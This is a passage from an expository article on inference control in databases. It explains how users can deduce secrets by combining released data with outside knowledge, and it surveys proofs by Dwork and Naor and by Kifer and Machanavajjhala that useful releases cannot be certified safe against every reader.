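# Outside knowledge and the limits of inference control

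## What inference control tries to prevent

Inference control is any measure meant to stop authorised users of an information system from deducing information they are not permitted to have. The problem first arose in statistical databases. A census bureau wants to publish totals and averages about groups while keeping each person's answers confidential, but a patient user can sometimes work out a person's answers from the totals. From the early 1980s, researchers also studied the problem in military and government databases, which hold records at several levels of secrecy and serve users with different clearances. Inference control is aimed at users who log in properly, read only what the system lets them read, and reason from that to what it withholds.

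Many of these researchers concluded that inference control can never be complete, because nobody can list everything a reader already knows and because no program can detect every inference. Both reasons depend on what the control has to prevent.

### What an access check leaves open

A secure database assigns a level to each piece of data and a clearance to each user. Information is LOW for a user who is allowed to see it and HIGH for a user who isn't, so the same record may be LOW for a manager and HIGH for a clerk.

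Lunt and Garvey (1990), in *Multilevel Security for Knowledge Based Systems*, describe the two core rules of multilevel systems, which come from a model by Bell and LaPadula. A program running for a user may read data only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the data's level. It may write data only at its own level or above, so that a faulty or malicious program cannot copy secrets to a lower level where uncleared people could read them. A component called the reference monitor checks every attempted access against these rules, and designers keep it small so that they can analyse it completely, sometimes by formal proof.

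But the proof covers reading and writing, and an inference is neither. A user who draws a conclusion from two LOW records has only performed two permitted reads, so the monitor has nothing to refuse. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, therefore separate direct disclosure from inference. In direct disclosure, the system itself shows HIGH information to a LOW user, for instance when a query returns a value that some rule classifies as HIGH. In inference, the user deduces the information, often with less than full confidence. Their definition applies whether the HIGH fact is in the database or only in the world the database describes.

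Better access control prevents direct disclosure but does little to prevent inference. The US government graded secure systems on a scale whose top grade, A1, required formal verification. Ashby and colleagues point out that an A1 system is no more effective than one with the much weaker B1 grade against flaws in labelling and design, the source of unintended inferences. Sushil Jajodia, a database researcher at George Mason University, likewise warned at a 1991 workshop that a database meeting every A1 requirement would still leak information through inference (papers collected in Burns 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*).

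Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) had already given a further reason in *Secure Databases*. An operating system can break a complex operation into single accesses and judge each one separately, but this is not enough for a database, because whether an answer is safe depends on which answers the user already has. Some newer mechanisms of the time tracked where information had come from, but they did not account for what the data meant or what earlier answers had revealed.

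### The directory and the red badge

Suppose, for example, that a company has two sites. Its staff directory, which all employees can read, shows that Dana works at Site B, and that entry is LOW. Dana's project, an unannounced chip, is HIGH. Eli also works at Site B, in payroll. One of Dana's colleagues has seen her red badge and knows that red badges mean the chip project at Site B and maintenance at Site A.

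The directory entry places Dana at Site B, but Eli is also at Site B and has nothing to do with the chip. Based on the entry alone, Dana might work on payroll as well. Before seeing the directory, the colleague knows that a red badge means either the chip or maintenance, depending on the site, but doesn't know which site Dana works at. As far as the colleague knows, Dana could do maintenance at Site A.

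Dana has a red badge and works at Site B, where red badges mean the chip project, so she works on the chip. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every situation where all the statements in the set are true. Neither the directory entry nor the colleague's knowledge alone entails that Dana works on the chip, but the two combined do.

Nobody at the company has obviously mislabelled anything. The entry is harmless to nearly everyone who reads it, and people need the directory to do their jobs. A particular reader's outside knowledge makes the entry dangerous. Outside knowledge is everything the reader knows that did not come from the protected system.

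Real cases work the same way. Chen (2005), in *The Inference Problem in Multilevel Secure Databases*, retells two stories by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about the wartime secrecy around Los Alamos. When Ulam learned that he was to go to New Mexico, he borrowed a guidebook to the state from the library. The borrowers' slip listed colleagues who had been vanishing into secret war work, so he knew where they had gone. He could infer this only because he already knew his own destination and that his colleagues had disappeared. Later, from Los Alamos, Ulam wrote to an astronomer that he had seen the star Canopus on the horizon. He realized only afterwards that Canopus is not visible north of the 38th parallel, and that an astronomer could have worked out his latitude.

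### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

Ulam worked out where his colleagues were by finding the best explanation for the names on the slip, not by strict deduction. An inference channel is a route by which a user can infer HIGH information from LOW information, either with certainty or with raised probability. At the 1991 workshop, Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI International sorted these channels into three kinds by how firmly the LOW data supports the HIGH conclusion.

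A deductive channel exists when the HIGH information follows by formal proof from LOW data in the database. (Their 1991 paper called it "logical", but the later name stayed in use.) Dobkin and colleagues give an example in which nine contributors give money to political parties, and a database releases only group totals by industry, political leaning, region and the favour that the administration shows them. Each total covers three contributors, and group membership can be public. The sugar industry's total is $120,000 and the Northeast's is $90,000, and the two groups have two members in common. The $30,000 difference is therefore the sixth contributor's gift minus the first's. Further subtractions express every gift in terms of the first, *c*. The totals then give 9*c* = $540,000, which proves without any outside knowledge that the first contributor gave $60,000.

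In an abductive channel, the proof has a gap that the reader can close by assuming LOW facts. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel imagine a personnel database with names in one open table and salaries in another, while a secret table records which salary belongs to whom. A designer adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Start dates are not sensitive, and colleagues tend to remember them. Anyone who knows when a person joined can now find that person's salary, or narrow it down to a few rows. The missing premise, that this employee started on that day, appears nowhere in the open tables. Their method for finding such channels works backwards from the secret, collects the premises that would complete a proof, and leaves a human to judge whether a LOW user is likely to know them. They considered abductive channels the much more serious problem, because most real channels depend on an ordinary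 user's outside knowledge. Dana's case is an abductive channel because the directory alone does not prove what her project is, and the badge supplies the missing premise.

A probabilistic channel leaves the HIGH fact uncertain but raises its probability above an acceptable limit. Suppose an aircraft's destination is secret, but its range, payload and departure airfield are not. Those details narrow the set of airports it could be flying to, and knowing which airports can handle such an aircraft narrows the set further.

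How much a piece of data gives away is then a matter of degree, and Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure in 1986. Let H(*y*) be the uncertainty about a secret *y*, in the sense of information theory, and let H<sub>*x*</sub>(*y*) be the uncertainty that remains once the reader has *x*. Then

INFER(*x* → *y*) = (H(*y*) − H<sub>*x*</sub>(*y*)) / H(*y*).

The value is 0 if *x* tells the reader nothing about *y*, and 1 if *x* fully determines *y*. A colleague who has seen the red badge and thinks the two sites equally likely has one bit of uncertainty about Dana's project. The directory entry removes that bit, so its value is 1. The same entry has a value of 0 for a newcomer who has never heard of the badges and doesn't know which work is done at which site, so no single figure describes how much the entry leaks.

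Ashby and colleagues report that Denning and Morgenstern acknowledged weaknesses in their measure. The remaining uncertainty is difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine in practice. The measure also ignores the effort needed to work out the hidden information. An encrypted text nearly always determines the original text, since a reader could in principle try every key. The measure therefore counts it as a complete leak, even when no one could ever finish the search.

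### When KNOWN meets INVISIBLE

Denning also gave the problem its simplest formulation, in a note from the same year that Ashby and colleagues summarise. For each user, divide the data in the database into a set VISIBLE, which the user may access, and a set INVISIBLE, which the user may not. Let KNOWN be the set of data elements that the user in fact knows. There is an inference problem exactly when

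KNOWN ∩ INVISIBLE ≠ ∅,

that is, when the user knows at least one thing from the forbidden set.

By definition, KNOWN includes both the answers to earlier queries and external knowledge that the user brings to the database. Dobkin and colleagues had used nearly the same test seven years earlier, calling the forbidden set UNKNOWN, and had also allowed KNOWN to contain elements that the database does not encode. In their party-funding example, a reader who already knows that the first contributor gave $60,000 can skip the long chain of subtractions and calculate the sixth contributor's gift from two totals: $120,000 − $90,000 + $60,000 = $90,000.

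For the test to work, KNOWN must include what the user can conclude as well as what they have read or heard. Otherwise Dana's colleague, who has both the badge and the directory entry, would pass the test until they made the connection. In 1984, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer called a set of data inferentially closed if it contains everything that one can infer from its members, and said the problem arises when a set of permitted answers is not closed. As Chen observes, however, they did not consider information from outside the database. A full statement needs a KNOWN that includes outside facts and a closure that includes their consequences.

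Under this test, whether the company has an inference problem with Dana's directory entry depends on who reads it, even though the entry releases one fact under one set of labels. The colleague already knows about the badge and what it means, learns from the directory that Dana is at Site B, and concludes that Dana works on the chip, a fact in INVISIBLE. For the newcomer, who reads the same entry, KNOWN and INVISIBLE do not overlap.

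This makes a database hard to check, and much of the literature avoids the difficulty by adopting the closed-world assumption, which is that users reason only from what is in the database. In Jajodia's version, if a user can derive *Y* from *X*, then both *X* and *Y* are in the database. His paper in the volume edited by Burns explains that the biggest obstacle is that nobody can determine precisely what a user knows, and that the assumption at least makes the problem manageable. Denning adopted it too, in the same note that put external knowledge into KNOWN.

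Ashby and colleagues list eleven types of information that people use to make inferences. The closed-world assumption covers seven of them, including table and column names, constraints on values, stored data, statistics, and the fact that a record is absent or has changed. It leaves out four: data meanings known only to people in the field, specialised knowledge of the field, common knowledge, and common sense. An adversary would use all four. Under the closed-world assumption, Dana's directory entry passes inspection because the directory contains nothing about badges.

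Complete inference control drops the assumption. It requires that no user, whatever they already know, can infer any HIGH information from what the system releases. It therefore counts only inferences to which a release contributes. If the colleague had walked past the chip laboratory and seen Dana at work there, KNOWN would overlap INVISIBLE before anyone opened the directory. Denning's test, read literally, would report an inference problem, although the directory had contributed nothing to it. Complete control is fairer to the system in this respect, but far more demanding in every other. It is not enough that the newcomer, or even most employees, learn nothing from Dana's entry. To establish complete control using KNOWN and INVISIBLE, a defender would have to write down everything that every possible reader might already know, including the meaning of a red badge, and then follow every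 line of reasoning from there to the chip.

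## The argument from what users already know

Nobody can write that list, and many database researchers concluded that inference control would therefore always have gaps. Most of them gave the reasoning in a sentence or two. Written out in full, with K standing for a reader's outside knowledge, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What a reader can infer from a release depends on the release together with K.
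2. K includes expertise in the field, common knowledge and common sense, as well as stray facts about particular people and places.
3. A defender cannot list K for every possible reader.
4. To certify that a release is safe for every reader, a defender must check it against K.
5. Therefore, no defender can certify that a useful system has complete inference control.

Certifying a system, in this sense, means showing in advance, on grounds an outside evaluator could check, that no user will be able to infer HIGH information from it. A system is useful if it tells uncleared users things they do not already know. The conclusion concerns what a defender can show. A staff directory may be safe because none of its readers happens to know the missing fact, but its owner would have no way to show that.

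### From a 1987 policy to a general verdict

Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, included protection against outside knowledge in a policy for databases that users can only read. The policy lets a user read an item on two conditions. The user's clearance must be at least as high as the item's level, as in any multilevel system. The user must also be unable to learn anything new and unauthorised by combining the item with everything they have read before and with knowledge "gleaned from the outside world". The second condition is very nearly the definition of complete inference control, which also considers only what a release adds to what the user knows.

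Thuraisingham's mathematical version of the policy leaves out outside knowledge. For each level L she defines an environment E(L), which contains every answer that users at L may properly receive. A new answer R has the right level if nobody can infer anything above L from R and E(L), and the same holds for each higher level and its environment. Because R and E(L) both come from the database, the condition covers users who remember all their earlier answers, but not users who also know things from other sources.

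She added some outside knowledge back by attaching a rule base to the database. The rule base holds facts and constraints as formulas of first-order logic, and a program called an inference engine derives their consequences. A designer can record that a senior employee is anyone who earns more than $40,000, or that employees' names become secret if Reagan is president. Each rule extends the check to users who know one more fact, but only if a designer has thought of that fact.

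Matthew Morgenstern, Denning's co-author on the uncertainty measure, thought that eliminating inferences was difficult and perhaps impossible, because what people can infer depends on what they have already learned and on how inventively they combine information. Ashby and colleagues cite his paper *Controlling logical inference in multilevel database systems* (1988) for this view.

Morgenstern had also proposed a way to map the sphere of influence of a core of data, meaning everything that one can infer from it. A data item is safe for inference if nobody can use it to infer anything at a higher level. These definitions are exact, but the result depends on what goes into the core. If the core holds only items from the database, the sphere is too small for any reader who knows more, so the defender has to add that reader's K to the core.

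By 1996, Ashby and colleagues treated the matter as settled. Citing a research agenda that L. J. Binns had published two years earlier, they write that a general solution is not possible because nobody can account for external knowledge or human reasoning. Besides strict deduction, their survey lists induction from examples, analogy, rules of thumb, loose association and statistics among the ways people reach conclusions. Even a defender who collected all the information that a closed-world analysis leaves out, from specialised knowledge of the field to common sense, would still have to foresee what people might infer from it.

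### Why the list has no end

*Inference and Cover Stories*, a 1992 paper that Ashby and colleagues credit to Binns, shows how easily a few ordinary facts can undo a cover story, which is a plausible false or partial explanation that a database gives uncleared users in place of a secret. For example, the records might say that an aircraft carrying weapons is carrying food, because a blank in the cargo column would make people curious. The paper notes that an uncleared user may know enough about the world to find the story implausible.

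In one of the paper's examples, an open table describes a secret reconnaissance flight as a supply mission taking medical goods to Europe. Three other open tables link the flight to its pilot, the pilot to an organisation, and the organisation to a type of mission. Anyone who follows the links learns that the flight is a reconnaissance mission. A program could find this route, because all three links are in the database. But if the designers deleted the table that links pilots to organisations, people who work at the airfield would still know which organisation the pilot belongs to. They could still work out the flight's real purpose, and no program that examined only the database would detect this.

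In a second example, an organisation called XYZ specialises in Russian, and that specialty is confidential. Uncleared users see a cover story that gives the specialty only as "language". The designers include XYZ's real telephone number to make the entry usable. The telephone book shows who answers that number, and another open table shows what those people studied, so the number lets users infer the confidential specialty. The paper concludes that a designer must show that every true fact in a cover story, and every inference from those facts, is unclassified. The argument calls this task impossible even for a single record, since some of those inferences depend on facts outside the database.

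A long list might only mean a lot of work. Donald Marks of the US National Security Agency identified a worse difficulty in a workshop paper of 1994, printed in the volume edited by Notargiacomo (1995), *Research Directions in Database Security VI*. Several research groups, including Thuraisingham's, were building tools that helped designers write down the rules by which users might infer secrets. Marks objected that such tools cannot tell when the designers have found all the rules, and so offer no assurance that the designers have considered everything. Even if a list happened to be complete, nobody could recognise it as complete. (Marks concluded that defenders should stop collecting rules and search for links between the LOW and HIGH data itself.)

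The claim that K cannot be listed is an observation about people, which none of these researchers proved. It is stronger in some settings than in others. With a dozen users and a narrow subject, interviews might capture most of what matters. Even then, users go on learning after a release, and the release cannot be taken back. An adversary who sees that one fact is missing can also go and find it, as anyone could have done at the airfield by asking which organisation a pilot flew for.

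### Checking against the best-informed reader

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because nobody can list K, nobody can check a release against K. Mathematicians prove statements about all whole numbers without checking each one, and a defender might likewise prove something about all readers at once.

Deduction seems to offer a way to do this because it is monotone, meaning that adding statements to a set never removes a conclusion the set already entails. So if a reader cannot deduce a secret from a release, neither can anyone who knows only part of what that reader knows. The defender would only need to choose a body of knowledge large enough to include everyone's and check the release against it once, without finding out who knows what.

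That body of knowledge is difficult to choose. If it already entails the secret, the test is useless, because the release adds nothing to the deduction. The knowledge must therefore fall just short of entailing the secret, and it can do so in many ways. In the reconnaissance flight example, one reader might know the pilot and the pilot's organisation, another the pilot and what each organisation does, and a third everything except who is flying. None of them knows the mission, and each needs a different table to work it out, so a test based on one reader does not cover the others. To be safe against all of them, the defender has to withhold all three tables, although each is harmless to most readers.

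The reasoning about flights applies to any statement *r* that the system releases and any secret *s*. A reader could know that if *r* is true then *s* is true, without knowing either *r* or *s*. Once the system releases *r*, this reader can deduce *s*. For example, the colleague who has seen Dana's red badge knows that if Dana works at Site B, she works on the chip.

The one exception is when readers already know that at least one of *r* and *s* is true, which means that *r* must be true if the secret *s* is false. A reader who also knew "if *r*, then *s*" could deduce *s* without the system's help, since *s* would be true either way. Releasing *r* therefore adds nothing to any proof of *s*. For example, if everyone knows that all flights except reconnaissance flights file a cargo list, the system can safely reveal that a particular flight has filed one. That fact is evidence against the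 secret, so nobody can use it to prove that the flight is on reconnaissance. Few things people want from a database are like this, so a defender who insists on safety against every possible body of knowledge will withhold nearly everything else.

Withholding data also has limits. Ashby and colleagues point out that some data is already public, so raising its classification achieves nothing, and that law or national policy requires other data to be published. They also cite Binns's warning that raising the classification of one item may open new inference channels. Users who notice that an entry has disappeared may infer that somebody considers it sensitive.

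A defender could fairly object that most of these possible readers do not exist. Nobody knows that if the canteen opens at eight then flight 2946 is on reconnaissance, so hiding the canteen's opening hours for that reason would be absurd. But to dismiss a possible reader as unrealistic, the defender has to judge what real readers know. This is easy for the canteen, but for the pilot's organisation the defender has to know what people at the airfield talk about, and so again has to compile the list. The defender can have either a check that needs no information about readers or one that lets ordinary data through, but deduction alone does not provide a check that does both. Later theorems about side information extend this result to probabilistic inference.

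### When more knowledge means a smaller leak

Probabilistic inference lacks even the one-sided assurance of monotone deduction, because further knowledge can make a conclusion less likely. Suppose an airfield handles 20 flights on each of five weekdays, and two of each day's flights are secretly on reconnaissance. Every reconnaissance flight carries a camera technician. On Tuesdays, ten of the other flights also carry a technician, for training. The crew lists are LOW.

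One reader knows only the weekly totals: 100 flights, of which ten are on reconnaissance and 20 carry a technician. Any given flight then has a 10% chance of being on reconnaissance. If the crew list shows a technician, the chance rises to 50%, because 10 of the 20 flights with technicians are on reconnaissance. A second reader also knows the training schedule. On a Tuesday, 12 flights carry technicians and only two of those are on reconnaissance, so a technician on the crew list raises the chance to about 17%. On any other day, every flight with a technician is on reconnaissance, so the chance rises to 100%.

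Denning and Morgenstern's INFER measure is the share of the uncertainty about a secret that a piece of data removes. Its value for the same column of the crew list differs between these readers. Before seeing the list, each has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits about whether a flight is on reconnaissance. For the reader with only the weekly totals, the odds are even when a flight has a technician, so one bit of uncertainty remains, and none remains when it doesn't. Technicians are on a fifth of the flights, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.2 bits and the measure is (0.47 − 0.20) / 0.47 ≈ 0.57. The same calculation for the second reader gives 0.17 on Tuesdays and 1 on other days.

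| What the reader knows | Chance of reconnaissance before seeing the crew list | Chance if the list shows a technician | INFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly totals only | 10% | 50% | 0.57 |
| Training schedule as well, on a Tuesday | 10% | 17% | 0.17 |
| Training schedule as well, on another day | 10% | 100% | 1 |

If the acceptable limit is a 40% chance, Tuesday's crew lists are safe to show to the better-informed reader but not to the less-informed one. A correct guess about a real reconnaissance flight does the same damage however the reader reached it, even though the less-informed reader is wrong more often. A defender who checked only the best-informed reader would therefore pass a release that breaks the limit. To be sure a release is safe, the defender would have to consider every combination of facts that readers might know, including incomplete ones.

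Cover stories also work because new information can make a conclusion seem more or less likely. A reader who believes a false entry about medical supplies will think the truth is less likely, and a further fact can reverse the effect. In pure deduction, no added statement could make a reader give up a conclusion they had already proved.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. When the reader with the weekly totals sees a technician on the list, their uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Yet this case should worry the defender, because the secret has gone from unlikely to an even chance. INFER stays positive only because it also averages in the flights without technicians, where the uncertainty disappears. A low average can therefore hide individual cases in which a release reveals a lot.

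The table also shows why Denning and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could determine the uncertainty remaining after a release. That uncertainty depends on what the reader knows about training. To calculate it accurately for a real user, the defender would need an accurate account of that user's K, which the defender lacks. Thuraisingham had a similar complaint about a definition under which one fact reveals another if it removes all uncertainty about it. She found that nobody had a suitable formal account of uncertainty for databases, which was part of her case for using logic instead.

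Denning and Morgenstern's other objection, that the measure ignores the effort of reasoning, has the opposite implication. A check on everything that follows in principle will overstate what people actually work out, since few readers would bother to compare crew lists with training schedules. A defender could release more by relying on this, but would then need to know how hard readers are willing to think as well as what they know. The determined readers who will put in the effort are also the ones the defender most wants to stop.

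### Clearing everyone, or accepting some risk

At least one kind of system does have complete inference control. Ashby and colleagues describe a system whose owners mark all data HIGH and give every user a HIGH clearance. No user can then infer anything they lack permission to know, because every user has permission to know everything. The owners don't need a list of K. A system that releases nothing achieves the same result.

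These cases explain why the conclusion has to be about useful systems. The all-HIGH system reveals nothing to uncleared people because it has no uncleared users. But some people now hold clearances they should not have, and can read what they previously had to deduce. And because everything the system produces is marked HIGH, staff have to review much of it by hand and lower its level before they can share it. This is seldom practical for an organisation that deals with suppliers, customers or the public.

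Real systems fall between these extremes, and Ashby and colleagues argue that their owners should aim for an acceptable level of risk without spending too much money or losing too much function, speed or ease of use. The owner estimates how likely someone is to infer a secret under a given set of controls, and weighs this against how much the controls would hinder people who need the data for their work. On this view, the impossibility of complete control need not cause alarm.

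This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that inference control is pointless. It replaces a list of everything anybody knows with an estimate of what likely readers know, and an estimate can be useful without being complete. But the defender still depends on K. Ashby and colleagues give the example of an imaginary technology company that wants to hide which critical technologies it works on. Each employee's degree is open information, but all the degrees together would suggest what the company is doing, so a rule makes the full collection secret. Somebody then has to decide how many records a user may see. The survey lists everyone on a project, ten employees or a tenth of the staff as possible limits, but offers no way to choose among them. The right limit depends on how much the reader can tell from a handful of degrees, and an engineer from a rival firm can tell more than a clerk.

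The US Army's list of its units raises the same problem on a larger scale. Information about each unit is unclassified, because the Army could not work efficiently otherwise, but the complete list is classified. If the purpose is to hide the Army's fighting strength, a partial list of combat units may be enough to reveal it to a reader who knows what each type of unit can do, and that knowledge is unclassified and available elsewhere. Ashby and colleagues add that a reader might also estimate fighting strength from the number of communications units. A limit on disclosing combat units would not stop someone who knew how the two are related.

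Risk estimates are most reliable for ordinary users, whose knowledge is fairly typical, and least reliable for insiders, who know the badges, the pilots and the training schedules. Ashby and colleagues regard insiders as the main threat. An owner can reasonably decide that the remaining risk is worth taking, but that is a judgement about people, and examining the database cannot confirm it.

The argument therefore shows that, for most useful data, defenders cannot prove a release safe against every reader without assuming some limit on what readers know. It does not show that every useful system leaks to its actual users. Defenders can still prove that a release is safe for readers who know no more than a stated set of facts, and sometimes, as with the cargo lists, that a particular fact cannot help anyone prove a particular secret. A safety proof that assumes a limit on readers' knowledge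 is only as reliable as that assumption, and evidence for the assumption has to come from outside the system.

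## Proofs that a useful release leaks to someone

If a defender assumes nothing about what readers already know, one can prove that almost any useful release would reveal a secret to some possible reader. The shortest proof takes a few lines of logic and covers the release of a single fact. Later proofs cover statistics, even when the owner adds random noise to them.

### One "if" is enough

A reader who knows "if *r*, then *s*" can deduce the secret *s* once the system releases *r*, as Dana's colleague did from the directory. Add that one fact to common knowledge, and the secret follows after the release but not before it, on two conditions:

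- *r* and *s* are both true.
- Common knowledge leaves open a situation in which *r* and *s* are both false.

The first condition ensures that the extra fact is true, so the reader knows it. The second keeps the secret safe until the release, because "if *r*, then *s*" allows both to be false. The cargo lists failed the second condition.

Dana's directory entry meets both conditions, since as far as employees generally know, she might do maintenance at Site A. Changing the badges would not make the entry safe, because someone could learn the extra fact from another source. For example, a friend might know it because Dana once said that only the chip project could make her move to Site B.

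A critic could object that the extra fact reveals part of the secret by itself. Suppose a reader thinks that *r* and *s* are independent and each 50% likely, so there are four equally likely situations. "If *r*, then *s*" rules out one of them. The secret, *s*, is true in two of the remaining three, so its probability rises from 50% to 67% before anyone opens the directory.

The slightly different fact "*r* if and only if *s*" avoids this. It leaves two of the four situations possible, and the secret is true in one of them, so its chance stays at 50% until the release raises it to 100%. This works only because the reader gave *r* a 50% chance. If the reader had been 90% sure of *r*, the new fact alone would have raised the chance of *s* to 90%. A release can reveal a secret without any earlier leak only if it is hard to predict, and a predictable release would be of little use.

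### The goal that Dalenius did not quite set

The statistical version of the proof concerns the goal that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. This goal is usually credited to a 1977 paper by the statistician Tore Dalenius. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) presents a sentence to this effect as a quotation from Dalenius, but the sentence is a later paraphrase, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out.

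In a text reprinted in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), Dalenius defines disclosure but does not require releases to avoid it entirely. Disclosure occurs if the released statistics let someone determine a value "more accurately than is possible without access" to them. The value may belong to someone the survey did not cover.

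Dalenius served on the subcommittee that wrote the American report. The subcommittee warned against requiring zero risk of disclosure in this sense, because such a rule would end a large proportion of all statistical releases. So statisticians already believed, without a formal proof, that useful statistics always disclose something.

### A hint that is worthless alone

Cynthia Dwork turned this belief into a theorem in *Differential Privacy* (2006). Dwork and Naor (2010) gave an extended version in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Both papers introduce it with the same example. Suppose that a person's exact height is secret, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows little about her height.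 If the database then gives that average as 66 inches, they can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall.

Gross need not be in the database for this to happen. Deleting her record, or never collecting it, would not have protected her.

The theorem generalises the example to almost any secret and any useful release. Its set-up has four parts:

- **The data.** The database comes from a probability distribution that everyone knows. The distribution represents readers' shared knowledge, for example that everyone in the data owns at least two pets. A mechanism, which is any procedure for publishing tables or answering queries, turns the database into a release.
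- **Utility.** There is a list *w* of answers to yes-or-no questions about the data. The release is useful if readers can learn all or most of *w* from it and could not have predicted *w* beforehand. The theorem needs this requirement, because a blank page leaks nothing.
- **Breach.** A program inspects the database and a proposed secret, and decides whether stating that secret would be a breach. Knowing the distribution must not be enough to produce a breach, while knowing the whole database must nearly always be enough.
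- **Readers.** Two readers receive the same hint, prepared by someone who has seen the database. The adversary also sees the release, and the other reader, called the simulator, does not.

Dwork and Naor prove that for any mechanism and any such definition of a breach, there is a way of preparing hints, and an adversary, such that

Pr[the adversary produces a breach] − Pr[the simulator produces a breach] ≥ Δ,

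however clever the simulator is, with Δ close to 1. The hint is nearly worthless alone and nearly always sufficient with the release.

The proof is easiest to follow when the release reveals all of *w*:

1. The person preparing the hint finds a secret *s* in the database, written as ℓ binary digits, and works out *w*.
2. They choose a random seed and use it to condense *w* into ℓ digits that are almost perfectly random. These digits are the pad, *p*. A standard procedure, known as a randomness extractor, does this for any source that is unpredictable enough.
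3. They combine *s* and *p* digit by digit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The hint consists of the seed and the result, *s* ⊕ *p*.
4. The adversary reads *w* in the release, recomputes *p* with the seed, and combines *p* with *s* ⊕ *p*. This recovers *s*.
5. The simulator does not know *w*, so *p* looks random to them. Whatever the secret is, *s* ⊕ *p* then looks random too.

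The hint is a message encrypted with a one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, and the release supplies the key. If the message is a single binary digit *s* and the key is *r*, an encrypted result of 0 means "*r* if and only if *s*". This is the fact that left Dana's secret at even odds until the directory came out.

How much *w* must vary depends on the length of the secret. Dwork and Naor measure the unpredictability of *w* by its min-entropy, which is −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits when the most likely value of *w* has probability *q*. For a secret of ℓ bits, their proof requires a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) bits, where δ is the amount by which the pad may fall short of perfect randomness. For a 10-bit secret and δ = 1/1024, that is 30 + 20 = 50 bits, the unpredictability of 50 fair coin tosses.

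The gap between the two readers is

Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>),

where γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length, and μ is the best chance of a breach for someone who sees the release without the hint. If every database contains such a secret and nobody without the hint can do better than guess ten digits blindly, the gap is 1 − 3/1024, or about 99.7 percentage points.

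Adding noise to the release does not defeat the attack as long as the release stays useful. If readers learn only an approximation of *w*, the hint can include a correction string that lets anyone with a close enough approximation recover the same pad. The string might itself leak something, so the person preparing the hint first runs the mechanism and calculates the string from its output, which is assumed to be safe to release. This version needs a somewhat less predictable release but little extra computation, so the owner cannot count on the attack being too slow.

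An eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message that they could not have learned without it, which is very like the goal credited to Dalenius. Encryption can achieve this because the intended recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A public database has no such key, since the intended reader and the eavesdropper may be the same person.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, stress that the theorem's proof needs the assumption that the release is less predictable than the secret. A short, fairly predictable statistic cannot supply a pad long enough to hide a long secret. The theorem therefore does not show that publishing one average could reveal a whole medical file.

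### No free lunch

Dwork and Naor fix one distribution that everyone knows and then add a hint. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala reach a similar conclusion without a hint in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), by letting the distribution vary. They assume that the release is useful, at least in the weak sense that it nearly always lets a reader tell some possible databases apart, and that the defender wants protection whatever process produced the data.

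The core of the argument uses two possible databases, one in which the secret is true and one in which it is false, whose releases almost never look alike. If the data comes from a process that yields each database with a 50% chance, a reader who knows this has even odds on the secret before the release and is almost certain afterwards whether it is true.

Such processes can be ordinary. Saeidian and colleagues recount Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example of a medical database in which one patient, Bob, has data perfectly correlated with that of many others. Suppose an infection strikes either everyone on Bob's ward of 100 or no one. A published case count that is off by about ten still shows whether Bob was ill, though the same error would hide the illness of a patient whose infection was independent of the others'.

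A mechanism that is safe under every possible data-generating process must give nearly the same output for every database, so readers learn almost nothing from it. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that designers have to assume something about the data. They later called privacy definitions without assumptions "a myth", in a paper quoted by Tschantz and colleagues in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017).

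### Must the outside knowledge be contrived?

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". The adversary's hint comes from someone who has already seen the database and encrypts a secret with statistics still to be published. Nobody would come across such a hint by accident, and anyone able to prepare it could tell the reader the secret directly. A database owner therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how many real readers know something dangerous, or whether any do.

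Ordinary facts can also cause a leak. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology illustrated this decades earlier with a table of average monthly benefits. In one state, 36 people receive an average of $190. Anyone who knows that the programme pays at most $190 can conclude that all 36 receive exactly that amount. In another example, five firms in an industry have total sales of $125 million, and a different source shows that the largest employs 80% of the industry's workers. A reader can reasonably estimate that firm's sales at $100 million.

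A benefit ceiling is the kind of fact that claimants look up, and they can learn it without seeing the table. Such examples show that dangerous knowledge exists outside proofs, but they do not make the theorem a prediction of what an owner's actual readers will infer.

Dwork and Naor also draw a limited lesson. They want researchers to address outside knowledge whenever they discuss limiting disclosure, not to give up on limiting it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* takes the theorem to show that the problem of inferential disclosure is "incompletely specified". A limit on what readers may infer has no definite meaning until someone states what those readers already know.

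### Smoking, surnames and what counts as a breach

Another objection accepts that readers will draw such inferences but denies that all of them are breaches. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a certain Mr S smokes can estimate his risk of cancer more accurately than they could have before the studies. This is a disclosure by Dalenius's definition, even though the studies may have been done before Mr S was born, and so without any data about him.

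Dwork and Naor themselves take this side. They and eight other researchers signed *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), a statement about the 2020 US census that responds to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate using census data with the Census Bureau's new privacy protection as they were using the 2010 data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

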